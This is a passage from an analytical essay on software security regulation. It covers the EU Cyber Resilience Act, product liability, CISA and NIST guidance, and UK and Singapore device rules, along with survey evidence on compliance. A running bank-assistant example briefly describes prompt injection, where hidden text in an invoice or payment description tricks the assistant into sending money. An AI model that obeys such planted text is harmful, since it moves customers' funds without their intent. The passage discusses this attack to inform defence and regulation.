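These acts do not require companies to prove their software correct. The Orange Book required formal methods for its highest grade, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act is deliberately "technology-neutral": it sets goals and lets manufacturers choose the methods. Manufacturers must include test reports in their technical documentation, but the requirement does not mention proofs. The contents list of prEN 18282 includes a chapter called "Verification and testing requirements", but the only methods it names are tests. CEN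 and CENELEC state in the introduction that the document does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

The phrases "appropriate" and "state of the art" might support a stronger duty. "Appropriate" ties the level of security to the risks, so a bank needs more protection for a transfer tool than for a chatbot that gives branch opening hours. This could justify requiring a formal proof for a small, critical program. But a bank could also argue that careful testing, limits on transfers and quick refunds are appropriate, and no provision rules that argument out.

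The act's confidentiality requirement gives encryption by "state of the art mechanisms" as an example of protection. This wording lets the legal standard change without a new law. When researchers break an algorithm, as Anthropic and OpenAI recently reported doing with some that are in use, manufacturers may have to replace it to stay compliant. The act also requires outside assessors to watch for changes in the "generally acknowledged state of the art" that could make an approved product non-compliant.

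Formal proof could become part of the state of the art in the same way. Verifying small programs takes much less work with AI agents, and a court or assessor might one day ask why a bank had not verified the program that authorises every transfer. But "generally acknowledged" implies acceptance beyond a few research groups and specialist companies, and most software companies still do not formally verify any of their software, so an argument that the bank should have done so would probably fail today.

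A proof can still help a company comply. Manufacturers that apply for an outside examination must submit evidence that their design is adequate, and a machine-checked proof of R3 would be unusually strong evidence. The proof would need to come with its specification and list of assumptions so the assessor could see what it covers. The bank would still need test reports, because the act requires them.

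### Compensation for defective software

Fines go to the state, so victims need a different law to get compensation. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects even if they were not careless.

A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements. If the manufacturer has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes a defect unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. A hacker's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Documents written for the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore become evidence in a lawsuit, and a missing risk assessment could cost the manufacturer a lot of money.

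Manufacturers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence would be hard to use for prompt injection, because it is one of the best-known weaknesses of language models.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. But it does not cover purely financial loss, which is a large gap for the bank's customers. If someone uses an invoice to trick the assistant into sending €5,000 to a stranger, the customer would probably have to rely on payment law instead.

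EU payment law generally requires banks to refund transactions that the customer did not authorise. This gives banks a direct financial reason to implement R3, as one would expect from Anderson's comparison of cash machines. The incentive is weaker if the customer approved a forged invoice, because the payment then usually counts as authorised.

### Are the rules too vague?

Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal problems in Articles 15 and 55 and shortcomings in how the provisions relate to machine learning research. One difficulty is that Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness but also to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and these requirements can conflict. The training that makes image classifiers easier to verify also makes them less accurate, so a provider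 that maximized resilience could end up with a system that makes more mistakes in ordinary use.

Lawmakers defend vague wording by arguing that laws should state objectives and leave technical details to standards, which are easier to update. This is sensible for methods, because a law that had required injection filters in 2024 would have forced banks to buy a defence that attackers can get around.

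The answer is less convincing for outcomes. CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is good enough, but they also let providers use alternatives when a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided they justify the choice in writing. Much depends on what each provider writes. A careful bank will produce something like R1, but an assessor or inspector would have to notice if a careless one had filled the same pages with general statements about resilience.

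ENISA has also drafted a *Secure by Design and Default Playbook*. Its practical guidance could help small companies that have no security specialists, but following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act. Only harmonised standards, the Commission's common specifications and European certification schemes do that.

### Are they overlapping or unworkable?

The bank may have to apply the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act, the financial sector's own security law and data protection law to a single app. Article 12 and the shared documentation reduce some of the duplication. The European Union has also told the Commission to request standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. These measures help, but the bank still needs lawyers to work out which rules apply to which part of its assistant.

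Critics who questioned whether the rules were workable have largely won the argument about timing. The Digital Omnibus on AI acknowledges that late standards and late national authorities made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". The delay to the rules does not guarantee that the standards will be ready. If prEN 18282 is published in January 2027 as planned, companies will have less than eleven months to apply it before the rules for Annex III systems take effect.

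In 2023, open-source organisations warned that the proposed Cyber Resilience Act could impose the same duties on volunteers who give software away as on large companies. In response, the final act exempts open-source software that its makers do not monetise. It also gives foundations that support open-source projects lighter duties and protects them from fines.

In the same year, dozens of security experts objected to the 24-hour reporting rule in an open letter. They feared that reports of unrepaired flaws would give hackers a tempting target, and that governments might use the flaws for spying. Under the final text, authorities can delay passing on a report for security reasons, and must limit access to information about flaws that have no fix. ENISA must protect the platform that holds the reports. These safeguards reduce the danger, but valuable reports are still collected in one place.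 ENISA could apply the bank's method to the platform, starting by stating precisely who must never be able to read reports of unrepaired flaws.

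## Rules outside the EU, and whether rules change practice

Outside the EU, governments have mostly tried to improve software security through advice, voluntary promises and conditions on what they buy. Their binding laws tend to cover narrow groups of products, such as internet-connected household devices. A bank that offered its assistant only in the United States or Britain would find plenty of guidance on security by design, but no general product law like the Cyber Resilience Act.

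### American advice and purchasing rules

The US cybersecurity agency CISA started its Secure by Design campaign in April 2023, asking software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security instead of leaving customers to configure and patch what they bought. Lai and Spring set out the agency's position on AI in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They argue that AI is a type of software, so its developers should begin with ordinary good practice, such as using memory-safe languages for programs that read model files and including models and their data in component lists. They accept that AI has its own problems, such as adversarial examples, but think these matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who can break into the server doesn't need to fool the model.

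This is sensible advice for the bank's servers, but it fits prompt injection less well, because the attacker in the Blue41 case needed only a payment description and did not have to break in. Lai and Spring also suggest restricting access to a model as tightly as access to its training data, because attackers can sometimes extract that data from the model. Following this rule would help with R2, since a bank could not train its assistant on customers' conversations and then offer it to other customers.

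NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SP 800-218) describes practices for preparing an organisation, protecting its code, producing secure software and responding to vulnerabilities. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, SP 800-218A, which covers practices such as checking the integrity of training data and protecting a model's weights. Both documents are advisory, and neither requires formal verification.

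The White House went further in a February 2024 report, *Back to the Building Blocks*. It recommended memory-safe languages as the most effective way to remove a whole class of flaws, with formal methods as a complement. Developers could run formal tools on their own code as they write it, or build on components that others have already verified. The bank could do both, by proving its authorisation program correct and running it on seL4. The report was also only advice, so no supplier had to act on it.

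The US government had more leverage as a customer. From 2024, before using certain software, federal agencies had to obtain a signed form in which its maker declared that it followed secure development practices drawn from NIST's framework. This condition was much lighter than the Orange Book's, since suppliers vouched for themselves and did not have to prove anything formally.

The Trump administration dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). It then made the form optional on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) told each agency to set its own requirements according to its risks, and listed NIST's framework among the resources agencies could use. Vought argued that the old policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments"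 and ignored insecure hardware. The memorandum cites no measurements to support this. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster, in *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), expect more uncertainty for suppliers because each agency may now set different requirements.

### Britain's AI code and product law

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and the standards organisation ETSI based a technical specification on it. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* describes 13 core principles, which are divided into 72 trackable ones and cover five phases from design to end of life. The principles include evaluating threats, protecting assets and keeping people responsible for the system. ETSI turned the specification into a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI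 Models and Systems* (2025).

The standard covers risks specific to AI, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Its core principles include testing and evaluation but not formal proof. Companies can choose whether to follow it. It is a European standard, but that does not automatically make it a harmonised one.

Britain has a binding law for consumer devices that connect to the internet or to each other. Since 29 April 2024, their makers have not been allowed to use universal default passwords. They must also publish a way to report security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The law does not cover a bank's app, but researchers can use it to compare companies' behaviour before and after a legal duty took effect.

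### Singapore's labels

Singapore introduced a labelling scheme for connected consumer devices in 2020. The lowest of its four levels requires basics such as unique default passwords and software updates. The second requires security by design, including an assessment of threats. At the third level, an approved laboratory analyses the software, and at the fourth it also tries to break into the device. Home Wi-Fi routers must reach at least the lowest level, but the scheme is voluntary for most other devices.

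A label of this kind addresses Anderson's problem that buyers cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one. It also shows shoppers whether the label is based on the company's own declaration or on an outside test. None of the levels requires formal verification.

| Measure | Legal force | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's campaign | Advice and a voluntary pledge | Not among the pledge's goals |
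| NIST's framework and AI profile | Advice | Not required |
| White House report of 2024 | Advice | Recommended |
| US supplier form | Purchasing condition until January 2026, now optional | Not required |
| UK AI code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Not among the core principles |
| UK device law | Binding | Not required |
| Singapore's labels | Binding for home routers, mostly voluntary otherwise | Not required |

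### Device makers before and after the UK law

A vulnerability disclosure policy explains how outsiders can report a flaw and what the company will do about it. Because these policies are public, researchers can count them without relying on companies to report their own practices. The UK government surveyed manufacturers before its law took effect, but far fewer took part than it had expected.

Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) report in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* on a search for these policies that their company has run every year since 2018. The sample has grown from 332 manufacturers to 491 and covers popular devices sold around the world.

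| Year | Manufacturers with a way to report flaws |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The share rose by 11.6 percentage points in the year the UK law took effect, about twice the largest earlier increase. Some of the new policies mention the law by name, so the law very probably caused part of the rise. But the share was already growing before the law, and in 2025 it grew by only 4.9 points, similar to the years of larger growth before 2024. The dip in 2023 came when the researchers greatly enlarged the sample.

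The 68 manufacturers that joined the sample in 2025 lowered the overall share with a policy. Sixteen of them (24%) had one, compared with 183 of the other 423 (43%). Of all 491 manufacturers, 136 (28%) also said how quickly they would respond, as the UK law requires. Some manufacturers do not sell in Britain, so these figures do not show how many are breaking the law.

Panesar and colleagues also visited online shops and checked the makers of the most popular connected devices in each.

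| Shops | Makers with a policy, 2024 | Makers with a policy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Six in the UK | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| Five elsewhere in Europe | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| Three in the US | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

At three of the British shops, every maker in the sample had a policy in 2025. Yet the largest improvement was in the United States, which had no comparable law in force. One possible explanation is that companies put the policies they write for Britain on websites that everyone can read. A change in method may also have contributed, because the researchers counted 29 makers at Walmart in 2024 but only the 15 most popular in 2025, and well-known brands are more likely to have policies. The number of Walmart's makers with a policy still rose from 8 to 11, so the change in method does not explain the whole improvement.

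### Policies that nobody maintains

A policy protects customers only if someone reads the reports and fixes the flaws. The barbecue maker Weber seems to have adopted its policy because of the UK law. On HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports for other companies, Weber scored 33% for responding within the recommended times, and the exercise-bike maker Peloton scored 11%. Tefal printed a link to its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked.

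Panesar and colleagues found several new policies in the legal sections of company websites, where security researchers are unlikely to look, and some that they could find only with a search engine. They ask whether this is "tick-box compliance", and it appears to be, although a researcher who has found a serious flaw is still better off with a badly placed policy than with none.

The password rule is different because it changes the device itself. An attacker who tries the same factory password on a million cameras will notice if each has its own. Asking whether an attacker would notice the change seems a rough way to tell better engineering from better paperwork. A disclosure policy passes this test only when it leads to repairs, which were not counted in these studies.

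Large companies may act before a law applies to them. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (Neef, Schlunke and Hennig, 2025) examined the 40 companies in Germany's main stock index. In spring 2023, half had a public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and by January 2025 more than 90% did. The Cyber Resilience Act had entered into force only a month earlier, and its duties did not yet apply. Only eight companies answered the researchers' questionnaire, and they named legal obligations as one reason for the change. They also complained of having too few staff and receiving reports of uneven quality.

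### Preparing for the Cyber Resilience Act

The component lists that the Cyber Resilience Act requires can help engineers respond to attacks. After the attack on LiteLLM, a bank with accurate lists could have searched them to find which of its products used that tool.

ENISA's *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026) reports a survey of 334 organisations at the end of 2025. In it, 43% said the act had "significantly accelerated" their investment in producing software bills of materials (SBOMs), and 29% reported a moderate influence. This is some of the best evidence that a legal duty creates demand for tools. But only 9% used SBOMs in a mature, automated way, while 44% were still running pilots or making limited use of them. About two-thirds of respondents were large companies, which can afford to prepare early.

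The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has surveyed awareness of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026) reports that 66% of 843 respondents in early 2026 knew little or nothing about the act, compared with 62% a year earlier. Knowledge may not have declined, because the second survey reached more people in North America, where awareness was lower, but it had not clearly improved either. Only 41% of manufacturers expected to comply fully by December 2027, and 39% did not know when they would.

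Manufacturers' habits had changed little. Liu (2026), in *The CRA Readiness Reality*, finds that the share of manufacturers producing component lists for all their products was 32% in both years. The share that simply waited for open-source projects to fix security flaws rose from 46% to 51%. ENISA's respondents may have been investing in tools that had not yet produced results, or may just have been better prepared than the Linux Foundation's.

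ENISA's *SME CRA Survey Report* (2026) suggests that small companies have started with the paperwork. In February and March 2026, ENISA surveyed 194 organisations with fewer than 250 employees. Just over half had worked on complying with ISO 27001, a standard for managing an organisation's information security. Only 24% did threat modelling for their products, although the Cyber Resilience Act requires a risk assessment from the planning stage. Among companies with fewer than ten employees, about 24% dealt with security late in development.

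These companies worried most about documentation and conformity assessment, with 128 respondents expecting difficulty with each. The most popular kinds of help included templates for technical documentation (73%) and secure development (71%). A good template could prompt a small company to ask who might attack its product, but the company could also fill it in without changing the product. Because the respondents volunteered, ENISA warns that the wider population may be less prepared.

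Some software component lists exist mainly for auditors. *Cloudsmith survey finds SBOM gaps before cyber law* (Knowles, 2026) reports that only 25% of engineering teams generated and verified a list with every software build, and that some produced one only when an auditor asked. Cloudsmith sells software for managing components, so it benefits from drawing attention to this gap.

Counting vulnerabilities would not settle whether the act is working, because if a law makes companies look harder for flaws, the count can rise even as the software becomes safer. More than 14,000 open-source projects together had almost five times as many published vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Lawson suggests that better scanners, AI tools and audits prompted by the act may all have contributed.

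### Promises that nobody checks

CISA's Secure by Design pledge asks companies to show measurable progress on seven goals within a year of signing. The goals include multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), fewer default passwords and the removal of whole classes of vulnerability. Companies decide how to meet each goal and how to show that they have.

The pledge grew from 68 companies in May 2024 to 367 by June 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). After six months, when 248 companies had signed, CISA's Jack Cable counted about 15 reports that showed concrete, measurable progress. He told The Record (*CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*) that the agency would not remove companies that did nothing, because customers would see that they had not published a report. CISA also planned to have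 an independent organisation assess progress.

CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* lists reports from only ten of the companies that signed its pledge. The page is undated and may be incomplete, so the other signers have not necessarily failed to report. CISA says on the page that it neither enforces nor verifies the pledge, so customers learn little from a company's signature.

Some reports describe actual engineering changes. Snowflake, which stores data for other companies, announced that by November 2025 it would block sign-ins that rely on a password alone, so a stolen password would no longer be enough to sign in. But Snowflake might have done the same without the pledge, and there is no comparison group of similar companies that did not sign.

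Leading AI laboratories also made voluntary commitments in July 2023. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) compared these commitments with established ways of managing security and found gaps in review before release, monitoring afterwards and response to incidents. It did not test whether the laboratories kept their commitments.

### Do legal duties reward proof or paper?

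Arzt, Schreiber and Appelt (2024) predict in *Position* that regulation will change what software security researchers work on. Researchers have long offered safer languages, code scanners and formal methods, but many manufacturers have not used them. The Cyber Resilience Act adds deadlines and fines. Most manufacturers assess their own products and are liable if they judge wrongly, so they have a reason to want methods they can defend before an authority or a court.

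Existing tools only partly meet that need. A code scanner usually examines one component and applies its own criteria for danger, while the act requires manufacturers to judge the whole product against a written risk assessment. A scanner might give the same severity score to flaws in the bank's branch finder and its authorisation program. A tool that used the bank's risk assessment would rank the flaw in the authorisation program first. Arzt and colleagues expect the law to create demand for such tools, and for ways to keep the risk assessment, code and user instructions consistent as the product changes.

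Their list of research tasks omits formal proof, however, and they call documentation "the key to compliance". The law lets a company decide which measures are appropriate, but a court can question that decision later, and a company without records would struggle to defend it. This supports the opposing view that compliance regimes reward documents. An inspector can quickly see whether a file is complete, but needs much more time and skill to tell whether a defence works. A bank with a weak authorisation check and excellent records might therefore have an easier inspection than a bank with a formally proved check and poor records.

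The tools that companies are building for the act show both tendencies. *CYBERFORT* (2026) describes a platform that links legal requirements to a company's security measures, risks and evidence. In a trial on a security monitoring product, the platform found at least one measure for 27 of 42 legal objectives and flagged the other 15 as gaps. It also imports results from several vulnerability scanners, much as Arzt and colleagues hoped. But the evaluation assessed only coverage, speed, the completeness of evidence and documents, and users' opinions. An objective counted as covered if someone had linked a measure to it, whether or not that measure would stop an attack.

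*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes using the same platform for a product in which a language model helps respond to attacks. Three of the five researchers work for the company whose product they were preparing, so this too is weak evidence that the approach makes products safer.

*Can I Check What I Designed?* (2026) finds that security standards require attention to both design and implementation but give little guidance on linking them. R3 could link the two, because the bank can use the same formula in its risk assessment and in the verifier that checks its authorisation program.

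So far, the evidence supports the prediction that law creates demand, but mostly for reporting channels, component lists and help with documentation. These studies do not show companies adopting formal verification because of a legal duty. This is unsurprising, since the rules they studied do not require it and companies have cheaper ways to satisfy an inspector.

Better tools could make it harder to rely on documents alone. Hans de Vries of ENISA argued in May 2026 that AI scanners leave companies no excuse for not knowing about flaws in their products (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software*, 2026). This goes too far, because no scanner finds every flaw, but inspectors could use the same tools to check products. They could also look for violations of a precise requirement such as R1 by approving a payment in the bank's app, changing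 the hidden text in the invoice and seeing where the money goes.
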